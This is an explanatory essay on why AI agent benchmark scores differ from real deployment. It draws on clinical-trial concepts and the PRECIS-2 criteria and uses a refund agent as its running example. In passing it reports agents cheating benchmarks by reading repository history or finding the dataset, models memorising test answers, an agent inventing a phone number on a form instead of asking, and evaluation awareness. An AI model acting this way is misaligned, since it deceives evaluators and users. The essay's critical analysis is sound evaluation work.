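# Agent benchmark results and performance in real deployment

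## Agents, benchmarks and deployments

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a command-line terminal or a company's own systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare agents. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment.

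In deployment, people who did not design the benchmark tasks use the agent on problems that nobody selected for it, and it may perform better or worse than its score suggests. Medical researchers face this difficulty with drug trials, and they distinguish a treatment's efficacy under ideal conditions from its effectiveness in ordinary care.

### The model and its harness

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. Much of the literature calls this a scaffold. The harness sends the model a task description and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, for instance to open a file. The harness opens the file and sends back the contents or an error message, which the model uses in its next reply. This loop runs for a few steps or thousands, until the model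 submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness. On *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark whose 94 tasks come from companies that use agents in their core business, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in the Claude Code harness and 53.45 in Codex. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) got 33% from DeepSeek R1-0528 on a coding benchmark where its developer, using a different harness, had reported 57.6%. A company that picks a model from a leaderboard and puts it into its own harness may therefore be running a combination that nobody has tested.

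Suppose an online shop sets up an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to a member of staff. Its harness connects it to the order database, the payment system and a chat window, and stops it from paying out large sums without approval.

### One benchmark run, from task to score

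SWE-bench Verified, for some time the standard test of coding agents, has 500 tasks, each taken from the history of an open-source Python project. In one task, a user of the algebra library SymPy had reported that the function kernS crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The agent receives this report, or issue, and the project's code repository as it stood before anyone fixed the bug. It looks for the fault, edits the code and submits its changes as a patch.

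A grader decides whether a run succeeded. It can be a person, another model or, as here, a set of tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves. The agent never sees the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of them fail on the old code and pass only once the bug is fixed. In the SymPy task, the test calls kernS on the same expression and checks the answer. Other tests passed before the fix and must still pass, which guards against a patch that fixes one thing and breaks another. The agent resolves the task only if both groups pass, so a patch that fixes the bug but fails a single test gets no credit. The agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

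SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, which contained many issues too vague to solve and many tests that rejected good solutions. To find usable tasks, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the originals. Three developers read each task, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to exclude it. This process removed more than two thirds of the tasks screened.

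The remaining tasks can be graded more fairly, but they are also tidier than most programming work. According to Brand and Denain, the developers judged that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. The selection favours issues with a clear description and one well-defined solution, which working engineers don't always get.

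A benchmark for the refund agent could follow the same plan. The designer writes a set of customer requests, each with a correct answer under the shop's policy, and loads a copy of the order database. A second model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with what it should contain and records a pass or a fail. The designer then restores the database before the next run.

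### What changes in deployment

In deployment, nobody screens the messages that reach the shop. A customer may ask about two orders at once, one of them a gift that somebody else paid for. Another may ask for a refund and, after it has been issued, decide she wants the larger size instead. The agent's information can also be outdated or incomplete. A warehouse worker may mark a parcel as returned while the agent is still reading the old record, the payment system may time out without showing whether a payment went through, and a customer service colleague may have promised an exception by phone without recording it.

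The shop also can't reset its system after each run, as the benchmark does. A wrong payment stays wrong until somebody notices, and a customer who receives money she wasn't owed has little reason to report it. The shop has to check for itself whether the agent acted correctly, because its runs don't end with a score as benchmark runs do.

Companies that run agents seem to know that benchmark scores are limited evidence of how well an agent will work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 75% of the teams in its case studies used no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product. In its wider survey, only 39% compared their agent with what it replaced, such as older software or human staff, and another 26% said no meaningful comparison existed.

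The study also found that 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in, according to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026). That figure is probably out of date, since agents have become far more capable in the year since. But benchmarks usually score the agent alone, while a deployment also depends on whoever checks the agent's work, and better models do not remove that mismatch by themselves. *READY or Not* (2026), an evaluation framework from the company Scale AI, tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases. Two of the systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked unaided, yet they offered substantially different trade-offs between reliability and the amount of human oversight.

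### Why a score can err in either direction

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that the same kind of benchmark can overstate or understate what an agent does in deployment. If they are right, a buyer can't correct for the error by marking every score down.

Benchmark tasks are the first source of overstated results. Developers can train models on any kind of task specified precisely enough for a program to grade, and training runs increasingly resemble benchmarks. A model may therefore become better at the benchmark format than at the work. Answers can leak because test questions are on the public internet, which is also where training data comes from. Some agents even find the answer during the run. Kirgis and colleagues list coding agents that read the later state of the project in its version history, and web agents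 that browsed to the dataset containing the benchmark. Designers also leave out most of the mess described above because it is hard to grade.

When benchmarks understate an agent's ability, it is largely because of obstacles that have little to do with the skill being tested. A capable agent can fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, or because it hits a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a service accepts in a given time. In some evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues reviewed, tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks. Faulty grading also lowers scores. On one benchmark, an overly strict rule for matching numbers led to a 17% underestimate for the model Claude Opus 4.5.

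When a benchmark has hundreds of tasks, the computing budget for each one is small. Kapoor and colleagues instead spent about $1,000 on a single task, asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They allowed themselves to step in if it hit incidental obstacles. The agent completed the forms, got the app through review and published it, with one avoidable intervention after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. This is evidence of best-case capability, meaning what an agent can do at least once with an ample budget and help with incidental obstacles. A single success can't show how often the agent would work in everyday use, which is what a business needs to know.

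SWE-bench Verified contains errors of both kinds. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found flaws serious enough to make 59.4% of the tasks extremely difficult or impossible. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, without counting any flawed tasks outside OpenAI's audit. One hidden test, for example, imports a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had put the share of bad tasks at between 5 and 10%.

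These flaws lower scores, but the audit also found that models had trained on some of the benchmark material, which raises them. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain tasks or their official fixes from memory, so their training data must have included at least some of this material. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning gave, from memory, the approximate version of Django that had introduced it.

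The best score at the time was 80.9%. If all 82 flawed tasks were unsolvable without prior knowledge of the answers, an agent without that knowledge could have scored at most about 84%. That close to the limit, further gains could come from memory as easily as from skill, and the score would not show which. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation too, estimating that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken. The faults included tests so strict that they failed correct work and tests so thin that they passed incomplete work.

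There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out. The refund agent's score might be too high because its developer trained it on very similar conversations, and too low because the model playing the customer sometimes gives the wrong order number. The shop sees only the combined result, so it can't tell how large either error is. Even an accurate pass rate would leave out some of what matters in deployment. A project's maintainers may refuse to merge a patch that passes every test, and failures that count the same in a score can differ enormously in cost. Kirgis and colleagues cite test runs in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, which a pass-or-fail score counts the same as a refund that is a penny short.

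### The "evaluation gap"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains the most prominent statement of the problem. The report is a review of the science by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". This definition doesn't specify whether tests overstate or understate utility or risk, but the chapter on capabilities says that they often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice.

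Bengio and colleagues give three reasons. Many benchmarks fail to measure the skill they are supposed to measure. Behaviour in use depends on who the users are and what they do with the answers. And no designer can foresee every way a system might fail. For the second reason, they cite a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warmer. The warm versions became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. This is good evidence that a benchmark can miss a large change in behaviour. However, the study covers models that answer questions. Bengio and colleagues discuss agents more briefly, saying that evaluations of them face similar limitations.

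The study credited with finding a 37% gap between laboratory benchmarks and real deployment for enterprise agents did not measure that gap. The figure circulates widely. Firstsource, a company that sells business services, gives it in *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* and attributes it to a researcher's study of six agents on 300 tasks. That study, Mehta's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), ran its agents only on benchmark tasks. The closest it came to a deployment was asking 15 people who lead deployment projects to rate, on a five-point scale, how ready the agents seemed.

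Mehta takes the 37% from an earlier Amazon report, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024). The citation is questionable because it lists as authors four people whom the report thanks for their help in its acknowledgements. Mehta also does not say which agents and tasks the number covers, or whether it means percentage points or a proportion. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) warns about this pattern, in which claims about deployment gaps are passed on through secondary summaries whose denominators do not match the claim. Until someone traces the 37% to a measurement, it is not evidence of the gap's size.

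## Efficacy and effectiveness, and what the distinction means for agents

A treatment's efficacy is how well it works under conditions arranged to let it work. Its effectiveness is how well it works for ordinary patients in ordinary care, compared with what they would otherwise receive. *Making trials matter* (Treweek and Zwarenstein, 2009) describes the distinction as whether a treatment can work versus whether it does work in normal practice. To measure efficacy, researchers tend to select patients carefully, exclude people unlikely to take the drug as directed, and run the trial in a well-resourced clinic. To measure effectiveness, they accept almost anyone with the condition and let clinicians use the treatment as flexibly as they normally would.

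Both definitions apply to agents. The refund agent's efficacy is how well it handles requests after somebody has tidied the requests, the database and the policy. Its effectiveness is how much better or worse the shop's refunds turn out with the agent than with the staff or software that would otherwise handle them.

### Trials for understanding and trials for choosing

The French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch (1967) drew the underlying distinction in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, where they sorted trials by purpose. An explanatory trial seeks to understand whether a strictly specified treatment makes a difference, while a pragmatic trial informs a choice between treatments. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* quotes Schwartz and Lellouch's version of the pragmatic question: "which of the two treatments should we prefer?"

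*Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* retells their example of a cancer drug that patients take for 30 days to make them more sensitive to radiotherapy. In an explanatory trial, the control group also waits 30 days, perhaps on a placebo, so that the drug is the only difference between the groups. In a pragmatic trial, the control group starts radiotherapy immediately, because that is what patients without the drug would do. The drug could do well in the explanatory trial but badly in the pragmatic one if the 30-day delay does more harm than the drug does good.

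An agent can also impose a burden of this kind. Suppose the refund agent works only if customers first fill in a long form. If every customer in a study fills in the form, and either the agent or a member of staff then handles the request, the study isolates the agent's contribution. But a manager deciding whether to buy the agent needs to compare customers who fill in the form with customers who ring the shop.

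The contrast between "ideal" and "real-world" conditions came later. *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials* describes it as a shorthand and gives a 1978 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment as an example. The shorthand is usually harmless, since people who want to inform a choice have good reason to study ordinary conditions, but a study can take place in the real world without informing anyone's choice.

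A trial of the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, gave an incomplete picture of its risks in ordinary use. The VIGOR trial compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in people with rheumatoid arthritis, to see whether it caused fewer stomach and gut complications. The investigators excluded people who took aspirin or had recently had a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack, and followed the rest for an average of eight months. Cardiovascular risk was still higher on rofecoxib, but the prevailing explanation was that naproxen had protected the comparison group. Rofecoxib left the market only after a later trial, with longer follow-up and some patients at higher risk, made the danger clear. Treweek and Zwarenstein think that if VIGOR had included a wider range of patients and followed them for longer, far fewer people would probably have been exposed to the risk.

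Neither trial measured the drug in ordinary care, so the case doesn't show how large the gap is, but it does show how a trial can miss a harm by leaving out the people most likely to suffer it. Such narrow selection is common. Researchers who surveyed 749 people in the community found that the typical trial behind an international asthma guideline would have admitted only 4% of those with current asthma.

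Efficacy trials are still worth running because they can show that a treatment isn't worth testing further. Treweek and Zwarenstein see no need for more trials if a treatment does nothing for carefully chosen patients under ideal conditions. Researchers still have to find out whether a treatment that succeeds in an efficacy trial also works in practice.

### Best-case capability

Research on agents also needs a concept that medicine has little use for, best-case capability. Like efficacy, it assumes favourable conditions, but one success is enough to demonstrate it, whereas efficacy describes an agent's average performance. The two can differ greatly.

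If an agent succeeds on each run with probability *p*, and its runs are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and its chance of succeeding every time is *p*^*k*. Over twenty runs, an agent with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, while an agent with a 90% success rate has only a 12% chance of succeeding every time. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test that uses the stricter standard. It grades the records an agent leaves behind, then checks whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row.

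Which figure matters depends on what it is used for. A spammer who wants to fill an app store can discard failed attempts, so one success in ten may be enough. A shop needs a more reliable agent because every mishandled refund affects a customer. Kapoor and colleagues are interested in best-case capability because it gives early warning of what may soon become cheap and common, even if agents can do it today only with money and help.

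### An agent in the App Store

Their App Store study is hard to classify under these definitions. It was the first experiment of CRUX, a project that runs what they call open-world evaluations. These evaluations use a few long, messy tasks, usually in live settings. Researchers judge the results by closely reading what the agent did instead of computing an average score.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, with its own Mac, email account and Apple developer account. Within 45 minutes and for about $25, it built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy and submitted the app for review. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and the agent spent the rest of the $1,000 checking every few minutes whether the decision had arrived.

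People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a crash in the harness, and only the fifth, for lost credentials, was counted as the agent's failure. But when Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for it, which the researchers discovered later in the logs. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and its store screenshot has formatting errors.

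The setting was pragmatic, with a real store and a review process that the researchers did not control. But they wanted to find out what the agent could do at its best. They held two rehearsals to remove bugs and checked on the agent daily. They also told it that it was being tested and which kinds of help it could freely ask for.

The run demonstrated best-case capability, but it is weak evidence of efficacy, because one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. It provides almost no evidence about effectiveness, since no ordinary developer used the agent and nobody compared it with another way of publishing an app. A study of effectiveness would also have had to count the phone number the agent invented, which made no difference to the CRUX criterion of getting the app published. The researchers suspect they encouraged the invention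 by telling the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help.

The study is explanatory by Schwartz and Lellouch's test of purpose, but it looks pragmatic by the later shorthand of real-world conditions. Such mixtures are common. Norton, Loudon and colleagues (2021), in *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent*, note that trials rarely fall at the same end of the scale on all nine features rated by the PRECIS-2 tool. Labels can also mislead. Norton, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Building internal capacity in pragmatic trials*, cite a review of 89 trials that called themselves pragmatic, of which 36% were closer to explanatory. A buyer should be just as careful with an evaluation labelled "real-world".

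In the second CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed its two papers and firmly rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

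In medicine, failure under such favourable conditions would be a reason to stop pursuing a treatment. For agents it is a weaker reason, because the same model might succeed in a better harness. This agent left more than half of its budget unused and dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and a better harness might correct such faults. But the researchers repeated one of the two tasks with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its own harness, and it failed in much the same ways. The result is therefore fair evidence about the agents of mid-2026, though it rests on only two papers.

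### Five premises between a score and the field

Suppose the refund agent passes 90% of a benchmark, and the shop concludes that it will handle about 90% of real requests correctly. That conclusion needs five premises:

- The shop's tasks and users are like those in the benchmark.
- The agent works under like conditions, including its harness, budget and human help.
- The grader measures the outcome that matters to the shop.
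- The agent behaves the same way in a test as in use.
- The field (the shop, its customers and its systems) stays as it was.

If the tasks or users in deployment differ from those in the benchmark, the benchmark score is an average over the wrong mix. Suppose an agent gets 95% of simple requests right and 45% of complicated ones. On a benchmark with nine simple requests for every complicated one, it scores 90%. At a shop where half the requests are complicated, it will get 70% right. The shop can correct for this if it knows its own mix of requests and the agent's success rate on each kind.

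This correction is sometimes impossible because the test includes hardly anyone like the people in the field. Treweek and Zwarenstein describe a trial of clot-dissolving treatment for stroke that found a benefit for patients whose symptoms had begun less than three hours earlier. Half of those enrolled had to arrive within an hour and a half, which almost nobody does in practice. For agents, the test may leave out people who want to cheat. Kapoor and colleagues describe a small shop that Anthropic let a Claude agent run. A later version made a profit every week, but journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, whose role was to attack it, still talked it into giving everything away.

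Different working conditions are harder to correct for, because they change the success rates themselves. If the shop's payment system often times out, the 95% success rate for simple requests no longer holds, and reweighting the benchmark results can't produce the new rate. The shop has to measure it with its own systems.

A score can be accurate even when the grader measures the wrong outcome. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a trial in which AI-written summaries cut the time clinicians spend on documentation. The trial would show that the summaries save time, but not that they preserve the clinical meaning or that patients are safe in later care.

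The premise about behaviour fails if the agent recognises a test and acts differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Adding tasks to the benchmark doesn't solve this, since each one is another sample of how the agent behaves in tests. Kapoor and colleagues argue that evaluation awareness matters less for capability, because an agent that publishes an app in a test has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. That seems right for successes, but it doesn't extend to conduct, because an agent that asks for the phone number when it knows it is being tested may still make one up in deployment.

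Even an accurate score can go out of date. The shop may change its refund policy, customers may learn which stories the agent accepts, or the developer may update the model.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) groups the failures it finds in education, healthcare and software engineering under headings that roughly match the premises about outcomes, users and time. It also observes that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the deployment outcomes they are supposed to represent. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that improving benchmarks will not be enough, because even a well-designed one leaves some gaps between evaluation and deployment. It proposes evaluating in stages instead, as drug developers do.

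Even if all five premises hold, the shop knows only that the agent gets 90% of requests right, not whether to use it. Effectiveness is a comparison with the alternative, and a benchmark score alone doesn't provide that comparison. The agent will make more than three times as many mistakes as the shop's staff if they get 97% right, but only a third as many as its old software if that gets 70% right.

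### How far the medical analogy holds

Benchmarks may not measure efficacy at all. Efficacy trials compare a treatment with a control in people, while most benchmarks have neither a control nor human participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) separates benchmarks from trials on this ground and adds that a high score does not imply that a model's users will do better on real tasks. A benchmark may therefore be closer to a laboratory test of whether a compound acts on cells in a dish.

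The objection is correct about most benchmarks, since leaderboards compare agents with one another and not with whatever a buyer uses now. The distinction between explanatory and pragmatic studies still holds, because Schwartz and Lellouch themselves placed explanatory work close to the laboratory. *Practicing outcome-based medical care using pragmatic care trials* quotes their view that researchers should normally do explanatory studies on animals and keep trials in people pragmatic. Some agents also have no user whose performance could improve. When the refund agent works unattended, a trial can use requests in place of patients and send some to the agent and others to staff.

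Most compounds that work in an assay never become medicines. A good benchmark score should likewise be taken as a reason to study an agent further, rather than as a slightly optimistic estimate of how it will perform in the field.

For agents that only advise, a diagnostic test may be a better model than a drug, because a test helps patients only if it leads to better treatment. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Zhang, Phillips and van der Laan, 2026) separates a test's explanatory effectiveness, which is whether its result helps predict how much a treatment will benefit a patient, from its pragmatic effectiveness, which is whether using the result improves outcomes. The paper defines pragmatic effectiveness as the expected outcome when doctors choose treatments with the result, minus the expected outcome when they choose without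 it. Patients who would get the same treatment either way add nothing to this difference, so it equals the share of patients whose treatment changes, multiplied by the average benefit of the change.

The same arithmetic applies if the refund agent only recommends decisions to staff. Suppose it disagrees with them on 5% of requests and is right in 70% of those disagreements. If the staff always follow its advice, the share of correct decisions rises by 0.05 × (0.70 − 0.30), or two percentage points. An agent with an excellent benchmark score could produce a gain that small, or no gain if the staff ignore its advice.

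A more serious problem with the analogy is that developers replace models within months, while a drug stays the same molecule for decades. The App Store study used Claude Opus 4.6. The second CRUX study, dated August 2026, used Opus 4.8, and its researchers were already planning to test Opus 5 and Fable 5. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports only the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the researchers tested. By the time researchers publish the results of a year-long trial, nobody may be using that combination.

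The best reply is that a study design can be reused after its results go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues can take new unpublished papers and ask each new model the same kind of question. A shop can likewise keep its outcome measure and its comparison with staff, and rerun the study whenever the model changes. Some of its findings, such as how often busy staff notice a wrong refund, may still hold for the new model, though that would need checking too. This approach works for quick, cheap studies but doesn't help much with harms that take a year to appear.

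Results can also fail to transfer from one place to another, even when they come from pragmatic trials. *Pragmatic trials and implementation science* argues that such trials cannot claim wide applicability, despite many assertions that they can. Treweek and Zwarenstein, who favour pragmatic trials, accept that context matters. Their example is a Dutch trial of web-based help for problem drinkers, which required internet access. At the time, 88% of people in the Netherlands had it, compared with just under 30% in Poland. Similarly, if one shop finds its refund agent effective, another would have to ask how similar its own customers and staff are before expecting the same result.

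Developers can train a model to do well on a particular test, whereas a drug company can choose a favourable trial but can't train its drug to do well in it. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading platform for running benchmarks, is also a training platform. They also mention models that always guess on multiple-choice medical questions. Guessing raises the score but is dangerous in a system that supports clinical decisions.

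However, training towards a measure does damage only where the measure and the goal differ. If a developer trained the refund agent on whether each payment still looked correct three months later, most of the improvement would be real. This risk is a reason to measure outcomes close to what people care about, and to test on tasks no developer has seen.

Agents are much easier to study than patients in one respect, because an evaluator can start two identical copies of an agent on the same refund request and change one instruction for one of them, while a doctor can't observe the same patient with and without a drug at the same time. *Model Medicine* (2026) claims that such comparisons give perfect control over confounding, meaning differences between the groups other than the treatment. A model's replies vary from run to run, so one pair of runs proves little, but a few hundred pairs may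 cost less than recruiting one patient.

That control is possible only when the evaluator can copy the surroundings as well as the agent. The shop can restore a test database, but it can't make a customer forget the agent's first reply. Randomisation is still useful in such cases. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) sets out a method for studying human interventions, such as checking a tool call before the agent makes it, by randomising them at different points within a single run. Evaluators can also use the data to estimate how other intervention policies would perform, and the method needs access only to the agent's inputs and outputs. The shop could use it to learn when its staff should step in, without repeating a conversation with the same customer.

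## The nine PRECIS-2 criteria applied to agent evaluations

An agent evaluation can be pragmatic in some respects and explanatory in others, as the App Store study was, so a buyer learns little from a single label. PRECIS-2 replaces the label with ratings on nine criteria. It was designed for clinical trials, but most of the criteria apply to agent evaluations with little change.

A group of 25 trialists and methodologists developed the original tool, PRECIS (Pragmatic Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary), between 2005 and 2008 and published it in 2009. It covered ten domains, or features of a trial's design, and researchers marked each one on a line from explanatory to pragmatic. Users found it helpful but wanted a numerical scale and better guidance, and nobody had formally tested it. Loudon, Treweek and colleagues (2015) consulted more than 80 trialists, clinicians and policymakers,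 then published the revision in *The PRECIS-2 tool*. They dropped the domains that dealt with the comparison treatment and added separate domains for recruitment, setting and organisation, which left nine. Researchers score each domain from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic).

A trial team first decides whether it wants to know if a treatment can work or if it does work in ordinary care. It then makes a design choice in each domain, scores each choice and marks the scores on a wheel with nine spokes, with 1 at the hub and 5 at the rim. Joining the marks produces a shape that is wide for a pragmatic trial and narrow for an explanatory one, with a dent or a spike wherever one choice is out of line with the rest. If the shape doesn't suit the purpose, the team changes the design. Loudon and colleagues advise members who can't agree on a score to leave it blank and discuss it.

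A PRECIS-2 score depends on where people will use the results. A trial in the country's most specialised intensive care units has a pragmatic setting if its results are meant for those units, and a more explanatory one if they are meant for all intensive care. Someone rating an agent evaluation likewise has to know who will rely on it and for what.

### Who counts as the participant

Several PRECIS-2 criteria cover who a trial's participants are, how they are recruited, how closely the trial follows them and whether its main outcome matters to them. Participants are usually patients, but can also be clinicians or groups such as whole hospitals. In an agent study, at least three things could count as the participant: the request, the person the agent helps, and the organisation that runs the agent.

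The choice of who counts as the participants can reverse a rating. Norton and colleagues adapted PRECIS-2 for trials that try to change how healthcare professionals work, for instance through coaching or feedback, and called the result PRECIS-2-PS. A primary outcome scores 5 in the original if it obviously matters to patients, but in the adapted version it scores 5 if it matters to the professionals, and their job satisfaction qualifies. Suppose the refund agent drafts replies for staff, and a study's main outcome is how tedious the staff find their work. That outcome should score 5 if the staff are the participants but 1 if the customers are, because it doesn't matter to a customer waiting for a £40 refund.

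The most workable rule is to treat whoever receives the agent's help as the participant. This is the customer when the agent handles refunds alone, and the staff member when it only gives advice. A study admits and counts requests, but only the person behind a request can lose patience with the agent or complain three weeks later.

A study that assigns whole shops or teams to use an agent has participants at two levels, and raters should score the levels separately. In *Use of PRECIS ratings in the National Institutes of Health* (Johnson, Neta and colleagues, 2016), eight people rated each of five American trials. They found it hard to settle on one score for eligibility or recruitment when the domain concerned both patients and clinics. For example, a trial might admit every patient, but only at clinics that were keen to take part.

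### Which requests enter the study, and where it runs

Eligibility measures how closely the participants resemble the people who would get the treatment in ordinary care. Loudon and colleagues gave a 2 to a trial of drugs for Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis, partly because a senior hospital specialist had to confirm a diagnosis that general practitioners normally make themselves. They gave a 5 to a study in rural South Africa that accepted a crude clinical diagnosis of asthma, because the clinics had no machines for the standard breathing test.

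For agents, the explanatory extreme is a set of requests that experts have screened for clarity, and the pragmatic extreme is every request the agent would handle after launch. Excluding requests lowers the score only if the agent would handle them in ordinary use. If a shop plans to have its staff handle all refunds above £200, a study can omit those refunds and still score a 5.

Recruitment is about how participants reach the study. One asthma trial first recruited patients through a postal questionnaire, which tends to attract healthier and more motivated people, and Loudon and colleagues gave it a 2. When too few patients replied, the investigators also recruited people who had come to the clinic anyway, and the score rose to 3. An agent study is explanatory in this domain if the evaluators pick old requests from an archive or pay volunteers to try the agent, and pragmatic if it takes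 requests as they arrive. Recruitment matters even when anyone is eligible, because customers who sign up to test a new agent are probably more forgiving than customers seeking a refund.

The setting criterion ranges from a sandbox, an isolated copy of the software where mistakes have no consequences, to the live systems on which the agent would normally work. The number of sites also matters. *Framing the conversation* (Lipman, Loudon and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a scale devised for trials of high blood pressure, on which a trial at a single centre can score at most 2, even if the centre is an ordinary one. A field study in one shop is therefore a weak guide for other shops, however realistic it is for that shop.

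### How people run and use the agent

The fourth domain, organisation, covers the expertise and resources behind the treatment. Ten academic centres tested ventilator settings for acute respiratory distress, using extra staff and equipment that ordinary hospitals did not have. Loudon and colleagues gave the trial a 1 and noted that clinicians then struggled to apply the result in usual practice. An equivalent agent study would have the vendor send engineers to clean up the shop's order database, rewrite its refund policy and watch the logs throughout the study. At the pragmatic end, the shop's existing staff would set up the agent with the help that any customer would get.

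A trial can provide some extra help and still score 5 for organisation. *Effectiveness of Iodophor vs Chlorhexidine Solutions for Surgical Site Infections*, the protocol for two trials of skin antiseptics in fracture surgery, gives the trials a 5 even though the surgical teams were trained, because the training was as brief as it would be for any new product. Resources also don't count against a trial if they are an essential and stated part of the treatment. For example, if an agent's vendor includes a month of engineering in every contract, that engineering is part of the product under test.

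Flexibility of delivery measures how much freedom the people providing the treatment have. A trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depression scored 5 because no protocol fixed the timing or ruled out other treatments. A trial of drug infusions after caesarean sections scored 2 because its protocol was detailed and the investigators recorded departures from it. An agent study is at the explanatory end if the evaluators fix the model, the instructions, the tools and the step limit. It is at the pragmatic end if the shop can choose its own harness, rewrite the instructions when results are poor, and decide when staff should step in. That freedom makes it impossible to say exactly which agent produced the result.

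Flexibility of adherence is how free participants are to depart from the treatment. A trial scores 1 if it removes patients who miss their doses, and 5 if it encourages patients to take them no more than a doctor normally would. In an agent study, this criterion covers whether users have to use the agent. A shop that hides the button for reaching a person will learn how the agent performs with customers who can't easily avoid it. If the shop leaves the button in its normal place, some customers will press it immediately, and the shop will learn how much of the work the agent can take over.

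Loudon and colleagues advise raters of surgical trials to leave the adherence score blank, because a patient under anaesthetic cannot skip part of an operation. Raters should also leave it blank for a benchmark that no user takes part in.

### What the study measures and counts

Follow-up concerns how much more closely a study monitors its participants than ordinary practice would. Closer monitoring can change the result. If a researcher phones every customer to ask whether the refund was correct, customers will report errors they would otherwise have missed, the shop will correct them, and the agent's final record will look better than it would in normal use. A pragmatic study relies on records the shop keeps anyway, such as complaints and disputed payments.

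The score does not depend on how long follow-up lasts or how much work it takes the researchers. Two of the trial leaders Lipman and colleagues interviewed had marked their trials down because the data were laborious to collect, but only the burden on participants counts. An evaluation can therefore still score a 5 if the evaluators read every line of an agent's logs, as long as they don't intervene.

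Raters score the primary outcome, the result that a study is mainly designed to measure, by how much it matters to participants. In Loudon and colleagues' example of a programme to prevent falls among elderly people, the number of falls is a pragmatic outcome, while bone density and muscle strength are surrogates. The score also depends on how the outcome is measured. The Bell's palsy trial earned a 1 because three experts graded photographs of patients' faces on a scale that general practitioners don't normally use. For the refund agent, a pragmatic outcome is that the customer gets the right amount and doesn't have to ask again. An explanatory one is a second model's rating of how well the agent followed the policy.

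The last domain, primary analysis, concerns whether the analysis includes all the data. The most pragmatic approach is to analyse everyone in their assigned group, whether or not they took the treatment. For agents, the difficult cases are refusals, abandoned runs and handoffs to staff.

Suppose a shop assigns 1,000 requests to the agent. In 100 of them the customer gives up, and in 150 the agent passes the request to staff, who settle 140 correctly. The agent completes the other 750 and gets 690 right. A vendor could truthfully report that the agent was right in 92% of the requests it completed. But the agent and staff together settled 830 of the 1,000 requests correctly, and that 83% is the figure to compare with what staff achieve alone.

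### Rating a benchmark and a field study

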